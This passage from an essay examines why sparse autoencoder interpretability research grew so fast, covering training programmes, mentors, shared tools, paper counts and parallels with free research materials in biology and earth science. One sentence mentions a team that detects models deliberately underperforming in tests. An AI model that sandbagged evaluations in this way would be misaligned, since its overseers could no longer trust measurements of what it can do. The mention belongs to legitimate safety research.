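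Scholars who are admitted face more deadlines. In winter 2023–24, they had to submit a research plan halfway through the ten weeks and give a ten-minute talk at the end. Ten weeks is too little time to recover from a bad start, such as spending a month collecting labelled examples that turn out to be unusable. With a shared dictionary, a scholar can have a latent and a page of striking texts to show in the first week.

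They also need work they can show afterwards. At the end of that programme, more than 60% of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Nanda tells newcomers that public research is their best credential for getting a job, a PhD place or a mentor. An ambitious project that fails may teach them more than a modest one that works, but it is harder to put on an application. Nanda does, however, think well of people who publish careful negative results.

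There are also few mentors. The 63 scholars shared about 20, and ten of the scholars worked with Nanda. MATS groups scholars into streams, each with a shared research agenda, so people in the same stream are meant to work on related questions. Most mentors in winter 2023–24 helped to shape their scholars' projects, while some assigned topics or offered a list. Mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each scholar. A mentor with so little time can give much better advice on a familiar method, because they already know how it goes wrong. A good mentor will stop two scholars from doing the same experiment, but their projects may still be very similar.

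By this point most newcomers also know the same tools. Someone who has spent a week loading SAEs at ARENA can start an SAE project on the first day, but a less familiar method might take weeks to learn. Scholars in winter 2023–24 organised their own "Neuronpedia interpathon".

SAE projects are also unusually easy to scope. Nanda's guide describes a common type with the question "what if we used SAEs for X?" A newcomer only has to choose X. Posts on the LessWrong topic page apply SAEs to radiology reports and YouTube thumbnails. Such projects rarely end without a result, because a dictionary with thousands of latents nearly always has a few that look relevant. Nanda warns against projects motivated only by this question, and by 2025 he considered incremental SAE work a fad. But he also tells beginners who can't yet pick good problems not to worry, because they can "cheat", for example by extending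 an existing paper slightly or taking an idea from a mentor. This is sensible advice for one person, but if everyone reads the same ten papers, many of them will extend the same ones.

Published lists of ideas can have the same effect. In July 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, posted a list of more than 45 project ideas. Suppose ten people in ten different programmes each choose one of 45 ideas at random. The chance that all ten choose differently is 44/45 × 43/45 × … × 36/45, or about 34%, so there is about a 66% chance that at least two of them choose the same project. If some ideas look easier than others, the chance is higher.

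A participant in ARENA's fourth run had a project at Apart, an organisation that runs research hackathons. At lunch or in the corridors of the shared London office, they met a LASR team working on "something very similar". The two groups had started without knowing about each other. The participant was pleased, and learned a few things from the LASR team. ARENA doesn't name the topic, so it may have had nothing to do with SAEs.

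Complaints about the choice of projects began before SAEs were popular. After the summer 2023 MATS programme, a reader worried that MATS was favouring legible projects with quick feedback over speculative and neglected ones. MATS replied that it was mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, meaning work on AI systems similar to existing ones. That explains why the projects were practical, but not why so many of them were about interpretability.

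### Three projects that became papers

Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski began their SAE research as a two-week sprint in Nanda's training phase. They wanted to know whether SAEs also worked on the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens. Most earlier SAEs had been trained on other parts of the model. They posted results for a two-layer model on 16 January 2024 and for GPT-2 Small on 3 February. By 6 March they had inspected all 144 of GPT-2 Small's attention heads. In June they and their mentors turned this work into a paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. When McDougall expanded his exercises that October, he had students practise on attention SAEs.

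Patrick Leask began with a narrow project, which led him to question SAEs and then to try to replace them. In August 2024 he, Bart Bussmann and Nanda posted a study of how latents for calendar terms are arranged in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, one of the layers covered by Bloom's SAEs. The following year, according to AI Forensics' *SAEs*, Leask presented *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. At ICML, another leading conference, he and his co-authors introduced an alternative to SAEs that is 100 times faster to train.

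Adam Karvonen worked on three projects to measure the quality of SAEs, all of which MATS lists among its research. In June 2024 he published a beginner's explanation of SAEs. That summer he and his colleagues released *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, which uses models trained on chess and Othello games because researchers know many of the concepts an SAE should find in a board game, such as a knight on a particular square. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues then tested whether removing latents could stop a classifier from relying on misleading clues. In December they and a larger team released SAEBench, a suite of eight measures for comparing SAEs.

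David Chanin, a member of the larger team, had come through LASR Labs. His group there, which Joseph Bloom supervised, had written *A is for Absorption*, about a flaw in which a narrow latent takes over some of a broader latent's cases. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, has a test for this flaw, and its author list includes many of the people in this history. A newcomer in 2025 could learn about SAEs from McDougall's exercises, load them with SAELens, look up latents on Neuronpedia, and then score an SAE on a benchmark that the makers of all three had helped to write. The tools were good, and it was natural for their makers to work together, but a newcomer could make a lot of progress without meeting anyone who would have approached the problem differently.

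### Did one mentor start the wave?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of the excitement to Nanda's "charisma" and to the number of "excitable young people" he was mentoring. Garriga-Alonso was himself a MATS mentor in winter 2023–24, so he had a good view of the programme, but he admits he didn't follow the SAE boom at its peak in 2024.

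A good deal of evidence supports him. Nanda was supervising about a sixth of the scholars in that cohort, and he had trained three times as many people as he kept. Others sat in on the training with no prospect of a place. Bloom, who later released the GPT-2 dictionaries and SAELens, was one of his scholars that winter, according to MATS, so Nanda's influence reached many people he never taught.

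But he didn't start the interest in SAEs. Conjecture's interim report came out ten months before his replication, which was a response to Anthropic's work. When his candidates read *Towards Monosemanticity* in a reading group, they picked up Anthropic's enthusiasm as well as his. Garriga-Alonso also mentions Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic released briefly in 2024. Anthropic's engineers had amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, so the model kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge. It probably introduced SAEs to far more people than any mentor could.

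A lot of SAE work also took place outside these programmes. In 2023 students on a deep learning course at MIT ran the experiments for *Sparse Autoencoders for a More Interpretable RLHF* on a single GPU through Google's notebook service. Apollo Research posted a new way of training SAEs in May 2024, and OpenAI released its own study of larger SAEs in June. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope came from teams at a Chinese university and a Chinese company. Shallow Review's list of papers, *Sparse Coding*, includes several by Nora Belrose and her collaborators at EleutherAI. By April 2026 the statistician Kris Sankaran was teaching the subject in a university course, using his own notes, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

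Nanda's influence was strongest among newcomers to AI safety, where a few dozen trainees a year is a large number. It is a plausible reason why so many of them chose SAEs over other safety research and why their projects were so similar. It explains much less of the growth of SAE research in machine learning as a whole. OpenAI and Alibaba, for example, would very likely have studied SAEs without MATS or a charismatic mentor.

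### Specialists who can't leave and beginners who need to start

An interpretability researcher complained in a forum post that people in the field drift towards increasingly esoteric questions that only their peers understand, and start to see interpretability as the solution to every problem. The researcher wrote that SAE work done outside a large laboratory probably won't interest anyone beyond the interpretability community. The researcher had learned to work quickly and be sceptical of results, but had learned little about training or evaluating language models, and so had few concrete skills to use elsewhere. As a remedy, the post suggested talking to people who don't work on interpretability.

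The writer acknowledged that this was one person's experience. Several prominent people in the field have moved on without much trouble. Bloom now runs a team at the UK AI Security Institute that has worked on detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. Joshua Engels, a fellow at MATS in winter 2025, co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested SAEs against simpler methods. But someone less successful, with two minor SAE papers and no job offer, might find it much harder to switch, and would be less likely to appear on a programme's website.

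ARENA's curriculum offers some protection against crowding, because participants also spend a week on reinforcement learning and another on evaluating language models, but many still chose interpretability for their final projects. McDougall responded to criticism of this in 2023, shortly after running the course. He said participants had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting interpretability research, and that interpretability was a good way to practise engineering. He doubted that it was drawing people away from other safety research, and said he had chosen it himself instead of a career in finance. He conceded that the latest course had arguably focused on it too much.

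His main defence was that the critics were judging the projects by the wrong standard. Final projects at ARENA are meant to give people engineering skills and experience of working in a group, and an impressive result is a bonus. Nanda makes the same argument about the throwaway projects in his guide. He writes that beginners should ignore novelty and fads at that stage, because they are there to learn, and should start to care about both when they move on to longer projects.

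Beginners can learn more from a familiar project than from an original one. When a beginner gets a strange result on a topic nobody has studied, it may be a discovery or a bug, and nobody can easily tell them which. If others have done something similar, the beginner can compare results. Bloom benefited from this when a reader spotted the bug in his ghost gradients code. Very few people could have spotted it if he had invented the technique himself.

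The argument justifies doing a derivative project, but not necessarily publishing it. Nanda encourages newcomers to write up what they find, and thinks people "generally overestimate the bar" for preprints and workshop papers. MATS reports that 75% of the 36 scholars who stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024 had released a paper, a forum post or code. Readers of these write-ups usually can't tell whether the author was trying to advance the field or to learn how to do research. Authors could state their purpose in the first paragraph, but many will also send the paper to employers, who may not be impressed by a practice project.

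## How many papers followed, and did the shared tools cause them?

The most detailed count of SAE papers is in the 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which covers language models and some work on speech and images. They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing, until 12 October 2026. Their search topics included sparse autoencoders, dictionary learning and activation steering. They found 199 records, merged duplicates to leave 194, and kept 138 after checking the scope and source of each.

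| Main topic of the study | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for studying latents | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Dictionary design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Speech and images | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
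| Total | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

### Why the totals are not a growth curve

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn readers not to treat these figures as a record of growth. They date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025. OpenAI's study of larger SAEs came out in June 2024 but counts towards 2025. Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper in September 2023, but it counts towards 2024, which leaves *Towards Monosemanticity* as the only study the survey dates to 2023.

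These delays are common enough to change the trend. Authors submit papers to ICLR in the autumn before the conference. The survey's references include 14 SAE papers from ICLR 2026, five from ICLR 2025 and one, by Cunningham and colleagues, from ICLR 2024. If all 20 are among the 138, moving each back a year changes the totals for 2023 to 2026 to 2, 22, 62 and 52. The count then falls from 2025 to 2026 instead of rising, although 2026 still had eleven weeks left.

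The survey's search also concentrated on papers from 2024 onwards, which partly explains the low figure for 2023. It also missed a lot of work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes a much broader search that covered every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, though the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic. Their page on sparse coding lists 43 papers and posts and estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people were working on the subject full-time. Only about 13 of the 43 appear in the survey's references. Even SAEBench, the benchmark suite by Karvonen and colleagues, is missing.

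If the survey included the same share of all SAE papers, the true total would be about 138 × 43/13, or roughly 450. This could be too high, because some of the 43 fall outside the survey's subject, or too low, because both lists probably over-represent well-known papers and so overlap more than two random samples would. The total is very likely in the hundreds, but the estimate of 450 is unreliable.

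The gaps affect the trend as well as the total. Studies of speech and images rose from 1 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, which accounts for 10 of the 13 extra studies that year. But Shallow Review's list for 2025 has at least six papers on image or video models that the survey doesn't cite. So some of the apparent increase in 2026 must come from which papers the survey included.

### How many studies used an existing dictionary?

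Lamsiyah and colleagues gave each study one or more labels for its approach to dictionary design. Studies labeled "adopted/comparative" use or compare existing dictionaries, and building one isn't their main contribution. Other labels record what the researchers did with the latents. Among the adopted/comparative studies, 64 described latents, 55 edited a model or built a system, 18 made predictions or diagnoses, and seven traced a computation.

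These numbers add up to 144, more than the 138 studies in the survey, because one study can appear in all four. For example, a paper that describes a latent for refusal and then amplifies it is in both the 64 and the 55. Because the counts overlap, only the largest is a safe minimum, so at least 64 of the 138 studies (46%) used or compared an existing dictionary. The true figure would be higher if any study used an existing dictionary only to edit a model, without describing its latents.

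An existing dictionary isn't always freely available, since researchers might have trained it themselves for an earlier paper or had private access to it. The label also covers comparisons, so a paper could qualify without depending on the dictionary for its main result. At least 64 papers fit the label, but that count is only a rough guide to how many needed someone else's published weights.

Many papers clearly used the shared tools. According to the survey, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, and a 2026 study of how Gemma 2 2B judges sentiment used Gemma Scope dictionaries for three kinds of site in the model. A study of Chinese and English grammar used published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that their labels describe the studies they collected and don't show how common each approach is in the field. Still, they found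 64 studies that used other people's dictionaries, which would be surprising if the practice were rare.

### Keyword and workshop counts

Other counts cover mechanistic interpretability as a whole. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports a search of Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". The search found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Over the same years, publications on "explainable artificial intelligence", a much older and broader subject, rose from 934 to 1,963. Publications on mechanistic interpretability therefore grew nearly eightfold while those on explainable AI roughly doubled, but growing eightfold is easy when the starting number is so small.

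Web of Science missed most of the activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the first workshop, at ICML 2024, received more than 140 papers, about six times the number in the index for the whole year. Workshops accept short papers, and this one also invited software, datasets and negative results. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop, reports that more than 600 people attended the one at NeurIPS 2025. The two figures don't give a growth rate because one counts submissions and the other counts attendance.

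Alice Rigg compiled a spreadsheet of ICLR 2025 submissions by searching for keywords such as "mechanistic", "sparse" and "sae" and skimming about 4,000 titles. Of the first 97 entries, 17 mention SAEs in the title, including a method for unlearning dangerous knowledge, a search for latents related to mental health, and a tool for writing radiology reports. Several others study SAE latents without saying so in the title. Rigg put the more interesting papers near the top, so the 17 can't be scaled up to estimate the number of SAE papers in the whole conference. But the conference received at least 17 a year after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

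### Five explanations for the wave

Free dictionaries, code and dashboards are an obvious explanation for all these papers, but there are at least four other possible ones. Anthropic's results and the publicity for Golden Gate Claude may have made people want to work on SAEs regardless of the tools available. Students may have hoped that an SAE paper would get them a job, since many MATS scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle. Machine learning as a whole was growing, so almost every topic gained papers. Finally, people may have built the tools in response to existing demand, which would make the tools partly a result of the wave of papers.

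| Explanation | When papers should appear | Models they should study | Who should write them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | In the months after each release | Models with free dictionaries | Newcomers with little computing |
| Anthropic's results and publicity | After October 2023 and May 2024 | Any open model, since outsiders can't study Claude's activations | People in many parts of AI |
| Hiring prospects | When laboratories recruit interpretability researchers | Whichever gives a quick result | Students and mentorship participants |
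| Growth of machine learning | Steadily, in step with other topics | Models popular throughout the field | A cross-section of the field |
| Earlier demand | Before the tools as well as after | Models that SAE researchers already used | People already working on SAEs, who also build the tools |

More than one explanation can be true. Publicity might bring a student to the subject, and a free dictionary might let the student finish the project.

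### What came first

The dates of the forum posts below come from *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2022 | Conjecture's interim report | Research |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues' paper on Pythia | Research |
| 5 October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Research |
| 23 October 2023 | Nanda's open replication | Research and tool |
| February 2024 | Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries | Tool |
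| 25 March 2024 | Neuronpedia's launch as a platform for SAE research | Tool |
| 31 March 2024 | SAE-VIS, code for drawing dashboards | Tool |
| 6 April 2024 | First version of SAELens | Tool |
| Late May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Golden Gate Claude | Research and publicity |
| 29 May 2024 | Deadline for the ICML workshop | Over 140 papers on interpretability |
| 6 June 2024 | OpenAI's study of larger SAEs | Research |
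| 31 July 2024 | Gemma Scope | Tool |
| Autumn 2024 | Deadline for ICLR 2025 | At least 17 SAE papers |
| October 2024 | Llama Scope | Tool |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Tool |
| May 2026 | Qwen-Scope | Tool |

The workshop deadline, announced in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), came two months before Gemma Scope and only days after Golden Gate Claude, so neither could have inspired many of the 140 papers. Neuronpedia had been open to SAE researchers for nine weeks and SAELens had existed for less than eight, which is long enough for someone who works quickly to write a four-page paper. Bloom's dictionaries had been available for longer, but many of the authors must have chosen interpretability before any of these tools existed.

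SAE research in particular was also busy before Gemma Scope. In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team noted several papers from "recent months" that proposed new ways to train SAEs. These researchers had to train their own dictionaries because they were studying training methods. Lieberum and colleagues mention "recent excitement" about SAEs in the opening lines of their Gemma Scope paper, and Bloom and Lin had opened Neuronpedia to help SAE research that was already under way. This is good evidence that the tools met existing demand and didn't start the growth in research.

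The survey cites 12 works as 2024 preprints. Four appeared between January and July, before Gemma Scope was released, and eight appeared between August and December, after the release. The rate rose from about one every two months to about three.

This comparison is biased towards finding a rise. Papers from early 2024 had more time to get into a conference, and the survey then cites the conference version. OpenAI's June study drops out of the count for that reason. One of the eight later preprints appeared in the first days of August, too soon to have resulted from Gemma Scope, and another introduced Llama Scope. Publicity could also explain the later papers. Golden Gate Claude appeared about ten weeks before Gemma Scope, and someone who became interested in SAEs in May might well have posted a paper in October. By December, Nanda described SAEs as "a big focus of recent mechanistic interpretability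 work". The dates are consistent with a large effect from the tools, a large effect from the publicity, or both.

General growth in the field can explain much of the later increase in SAE papers. ICML submissions rose 2.5-fold in two years, from 9,653 in 2024, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*, to 23,918 in 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026). NeurIPS (2025) received a similar number, 21,575. If SAE papers had grown at the same rate as ICML submissions, the 22 from 2024, after the correction for ICLR, would have become about 55 in 2026. The corrected count for 2026 is 52 by mid-October, or 67 for a full year at the same pace.

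On these numbers, SAE papers grew only slightly faster than machine learning papers overall after 2024. The survey is too patchy to show whether each new suite of dictionaries set off another surge, but it doesn't support that idea. The earlier jump is harder to attribute to general growth. Machine learning didn't grow tenfold between 2023 and 2024. SAE research probably didn't either, but it went from a handful of papers to a regular topic at the main conferences.

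### Which models people chose

The best evidence for the influence of shared tools is the choice of models. Gemma 2 2B appears repeatedly among the experiments that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe in detail. Researchers used it to compare SAE designs, study sentiment, remove dangerous knowledge and repair answers to questions. Google released the model on the same day as Gemma Scope, so SAE researchers outside the company couldn't already have been using it. Many other small open models were available in late 2024, but hardly any came with a dictionary for every layer.

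Llama 3.1 8B, which Llama Scope covers, also appears often. Qwen models may be starting to appear often too. In August 2026, three months after Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, a team posted a method called REINS that steers base versions of Qwen3.5 towards refusing harmful requests. The survey gives REINS as an example of steering with an adopted dictionary. The dictionary probably came from Qwen-Scope, which has SAEs for Qwen3.5.

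Popularity can't explain all of this, because researchers sometimes adapted their experiments to the dictionaries they could get. CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, compares ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. It tested SAEs on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B at layers 4, 12, 18, 20 and 25, because only those layers had available dictionaries. Methods that don't need a dictionary could use any layer.

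The big free suites are for general text models, so they are little direct help for the surveyed studies of Whisper (a speech recognition model), small Italian language models, and systems for searching text in several languages. Speech and image studies made up a sixth of the 2026 total, which suggests that plenty of researchers will train a dictionary if they need one. They may still have learned how from free code and tutorials.

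### Who wrote the papers

Authorship is harder to interpret because the same few people made tools, supervised newcomers and wrote papers. Nanda is an author of 12 of the 43 works on Shallow Review's list, and 20 of the 43 have at least one author among Nanda, Nora Belrose of EleutherAI and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Nanda is also an author of the Gemma Scope paper. When one of his students publishes a study of Gemma 2, it could be because the weights were free or because his team had made them and he knew them well. Readers can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the mentor by looking at the author list.

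Garriga-Alonso says the excitement about sparse autoencoders came in 2023 "and especially in 2024". Shallow Review's list mostly covers 2025, after that peak, so it reflects who stayed in the field as much as who joined during the peak.

The survey cites many more outsiders. About 20 of its references come from the 2026 meeting of the ACL, the main conference on language processing, where few authors would have come through an AI safety programme. Lamsiyah and colleagues were likely to find such papers because they searched the ACL's own archive, but the papers still show how far SAEs had spread. Free dictionaries would help a linguist with no experience of training SAEs. But a linguist might also have tried SAEs because they were widely discussed in machine learning, so these papers don't show whether the spread came from the tools, publicity or general growth.

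Hiring is the hardest explanation to test because, like free tools, it would attract students who want a quick paper. Rigg marked three of the 17 SAE papers "mats", which suggests that a fair number of authors were early in their careers. The label doesn't show whether they wanted a job, liked the subject or had a mentor who suggested it. A better test would compare the topics students chose before and after the large laboratories expanded their interpretability teams.

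### What would have happened without the tools?

Many papers use shared dictionaries, and researchers often chose models that had them, but this doesn't show that every paper needed them. If Gemma Scope hadn't existed, a well-supported doctoral student who wanted to study one layer of Gemma 2 9B would probably have trained a dictionary and published a few months later. A student on a ten-week programme might have run out of time. Neither could have compared every layer of the model. The 64 studies probably include all three kinds of project, but we don't know the proportions.

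The tools could also have made more than 64 papers possible. A researcher who trained a new dictionary with SAELens used free code but might not have adopted an existing dictionary. Someone proposing a new SAE design might have compared it with a released one, and Lamsiyah and colleagues would label that paper as design. Another researcher might have taken up SAEs after briefly browsing Neuronpedia and never used the site again.

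Without free dictionaries, some of these people would have written a different interpretability paper. They could have used linear probes or studied individual neurons, neither of which requires an SAE. The tools would then have increased the number of SAE papers much more than the number of interpretability papers overall. Crowding is worse if the tools drew people away from neglected questions than if they brought in people who would otherwise have done no research.

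Gemma 3 offers a way to measure part of the effect, because it had no full suite of SAEs until December 2025, nine months after its release. Someone could count the SAE papers on Gemma 3 before and after that date, and do the same for papers that use linear probes on the model, which don't require SAEs. If SAE papers rose sharply in 2026 and probe papers didn't, the new suite would be the most likely cause. But some of the new papers would come from people who had switched from Gemma 2, so the count would also have to include SAE papers on other models. Economists have used similar comparisons to study free research materials in other sciences.

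## What happened in other sciences when research materials became free?

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Cre-lox, developed by DuPont's own scientists, switches off a gene in a chosen tissue. The Oncomouse method, developed at Harvard, makes mice prone to cancer and other diseases. Academics who wanted these mice were supposed to sign a licence that required yearly progress reports, restricted sharing and gave DuPont part of the revenue from any later product. Few signed, although making a new mouse took at least 18 months. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to drop these terms for academic research, and the non-profit Jackson Laboratory could then supply both kinds of mice under a simple free licence.

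The University of Utah held a patent on a third method, for "knock-out" mice, but never enforced it, so those mice had been easy to get all along. Research on them gives a good idea of what would have happened to research on DuPont's mice without the agreements. SAE research has no comparison group like this.

### New people and new topics

Researchers who use an engineered mouse normally cite the article that introduced it, so *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used citations to track how much the mice were used. The study followed citations up to 2006 for 130 articles on mice under DuPont's patents and 2,041 on other mice, mostly knock-outs. It compared how citations changed in the two groups, so anything that affected all mouse research equally would cancel out.

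Citations to DuPont's mice rose 30% relative to the other mice. After a two-year adjustment period, the effect grew from 22% in the first three years to 43% later, so it lasted. It was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%, though from only 28 articles) than for Oncomice (27%), which the Jackson Laboratory had already been distributing in defiance of DuPont.

Most of the increase came from people and topics that were new to the mouse in question.

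| Feature of the citing paper | Change if new to that mouse | Change if already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (could be chance) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5% (could be chance) |

The citation index assigned the keywords, so authors couldn't make their work look original by inventing terms. The American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows that most mouse articles attract fewer new keywords as they age, but articles on DuPont's mice began attracting more again in the late 1990s. A line of research that seems to be running out of new ideas may therefore just be hard to enter.

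Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, a lecture at the Collège de France, reports a stricter test that accounts for a separate long-term trend for DuPont's mice. In this test, the immediate rise in citations is smaller, at about 15%, and is followed by a further rise of roughly 5% a year.

The agreements' effect on the total amount of research is harder to measure. Murray and colleagues think researchers put off by the licence had been doing other projects, and some presumably dropped those projects when the mice became available. The extra citations come to perhaps 400 or 500 a year, while the comparison mice received about 41,000. Even if every extra citation had come at the expense of the comparison mice, their citations would have fallen by only about 1%, too little to notice. Free dictionaries could similarly have drawn people away from linear probes. However, in the published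 version of the mouse study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

The result was similar for satellite images. NASA's Landsat programme has photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and banned sharing. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely.

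*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and compared blocks that had many good Landsat images in 1985 with blocks that had few. Cloud cover and technical faults had left some places with few clear images, so cheaper access should have helped research on those places less. Papers per block tripled in the well-covered blocks relative to the others. Highly cited papers rose sixfold, but that figure is less certain because there were only about two such papers a year for every thousand blocks. The result also held when the team compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science.

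Scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries gained the most. After 1995, papers by newcomers to Landsat introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one established user. Newcomers wrote more papers, and each was also 15% more likely to introduce a new place. They tended to work closer to home, and some brought questions that established users had ignored. For example, a researcher in China used Landsat to study the spread of a disease carried by freshwater snails in Sichuan. Nagaraj and colleagues had no comparison group for these figures on places, so other changes in the 1990s may explain part of them.

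In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres, which store and certify samples such as cells and supply them to other laboratories. They looked at samples that had moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise, and found that later researchers built more on discoveries whose materials were in these centres. Stern told MIT News that making materials available through these centres reduces the cost of later research and makes its results more precise.

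### The same study many times over

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) recruits about 10,000 people every two years for interviews, examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone can download the results, and free code libraries fetch them automatically, much as SAELens fetches a dictionary. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that used the survey to link one factor, such as vitamin D, to one health condition, such as depression. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

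*Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* suggests that some groups correlate every variable in a large set from the NHANES survey with every other and look for significant results. A recent round of NHANES has over 700 variables, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which happens in about one in 20 tests when no link exists. Testing every pair would therefore produce about 12,000 significant results even if no two variables were related.

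Suchak and colleagues checked the 28 papers on depression by treating them as 28 tests in a single study. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by 28 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28), and divides the result by its rank. The link between depression and blood pressure was the weakest, with a p-value of 0.044, so it ranked 28th. The 28s cancel, which leaves 0.044 × 3.93, or about 0.173, well above the 0.05 threshold. Only 13 of the 28 links stayed significant. Some of the other 15 may still be real, but the correction may also be too lenient, because it leaves out any links that researchers tested but never published.

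Some papers even repeated the same pairing of factor and condition. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counts 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, with three pairings having six papers each. The total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled over the same period, to 5,182, so exact repeats were still under 4%. Even so, similar manuscripts have overwhelmed the processes of some journals, according to Byrne and Stender (2025) in *More science friction for less science fiction*.

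Researchers had been downloading the same survey for years before the surge began, so openness alone can't explain it. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools made the papers faster to produce, and that paper mills, which sell manuscripts to clients, took advantage of this. They had no proper comparison group, only a count of papers mentioning "biobank", which grew much more slowly. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* mentions warnings about formulaic papers based on UK Biobank, which requires researchers to apply for access. So this kind of paper can spread even when the data isn't fully open.

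A boom in cancer research in the 1980s had more in common with the early years of SAEs. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) describes how manipulating DNA went from a rare skill to a routine one. Laboratories could buy enzymes by mail, follow manuals known as "cookbooks", and order probes, which are pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene. One laboratory needed a full-time technician to handle requests for its probes, until it gave its stocks to the American Type Culture Collection, a biological resource centre.

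The tools came with a theory that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, called oncogenes. Together, the theory and tools gave researchers a supply of what Fujimura calls "doable" problems, which they could tackle with existing staff. Similarly, the superposition hypothesis gave SAE researchers a reason to look for readable directions, and shared tools made it easy to look. The NIH listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983, when it created the category, and 648 in 1987, though some of the increase may come from relabelling existing projects. Fujimura argues that by 1984 researchers were taking up oncogene research mainly because so many others had.

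Her evidence comes from interviews, observation and documents, so it can't show how many of them would have joined without the standard tools. A bandwagon also doesn't mean that the research is poor. J. Michael Bishop, whose articles she cites as "rallying cries" for the theory, shared the 1989 Nobel Prize in medicine with Harold Varmus for their work on oncogenes. Varmus later led the NIH when it negotiated the mouse agreements. The subject may have been overcrowded in 1987, with its 648 projects, but much was left to discover. The breast cancer drug Herceptin, approved in 1998, targets the product of an oncogene.

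### Many questions or one template

NHANES is a broad resource, and many important studies have used it. The formulaic papers are narrow because they follow one routine of picking a factor, picking a condition and running a standard analysis. Landsat users could have followed a similar routine, but the images of each new place showed something different, and newcomers often knew which questions were worth asking about the places near them.

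SAE research partly resembles both the Landsat and the NHANES research. A dictionary for a general language model covers many subjects, and a linguist who uses one to study grammar is a bit like the researcher in Sichuan. But applying SAEs to one topic after another can easily become a routine like the one in the NHANES papers, especially among newcomers who took the same courses. The comparison with Landsat is also imperfect, because a picture of a new valley adds new information about the Earth, while a newly labelled latent in Gemma 2 2B adds one more fact about a model that many people are already studying.

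Both teams of economists measured variety partly by new words, either keywords or words in abstracts, which can make similar papers look varied. The 341 NHANES papers would probably score well because they cover 169 factors and 138 conditions. So would a paper applying SAEs to radiology reports followed by one on YouTube thumbnails, even if both used the same method. Some of the new variety in mouse and Landsat research may have been equally superficial, but not all of it can have been, because citations to DuPont's mice from leading journals rose 41%.

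The theory behind the mouse study also assumes that researchers avoid duplicating each other. In the model, a scientist who is free to choose has a probability α of wanting to take the obvious next step on a project. If p is the chance that the step succeeds, Π the value of success and w the scientist's wage, the project is worth αpΠ − w. With openness, if the first scientist doesn't want to take the step, there is a probability φ that a scientist from another project hears about the idea and takes it up. This raises the project's value to [α + (1 − α)φ]pΠ − w. If α is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, the chance that somebody takes the step rises from 60% to 80%.

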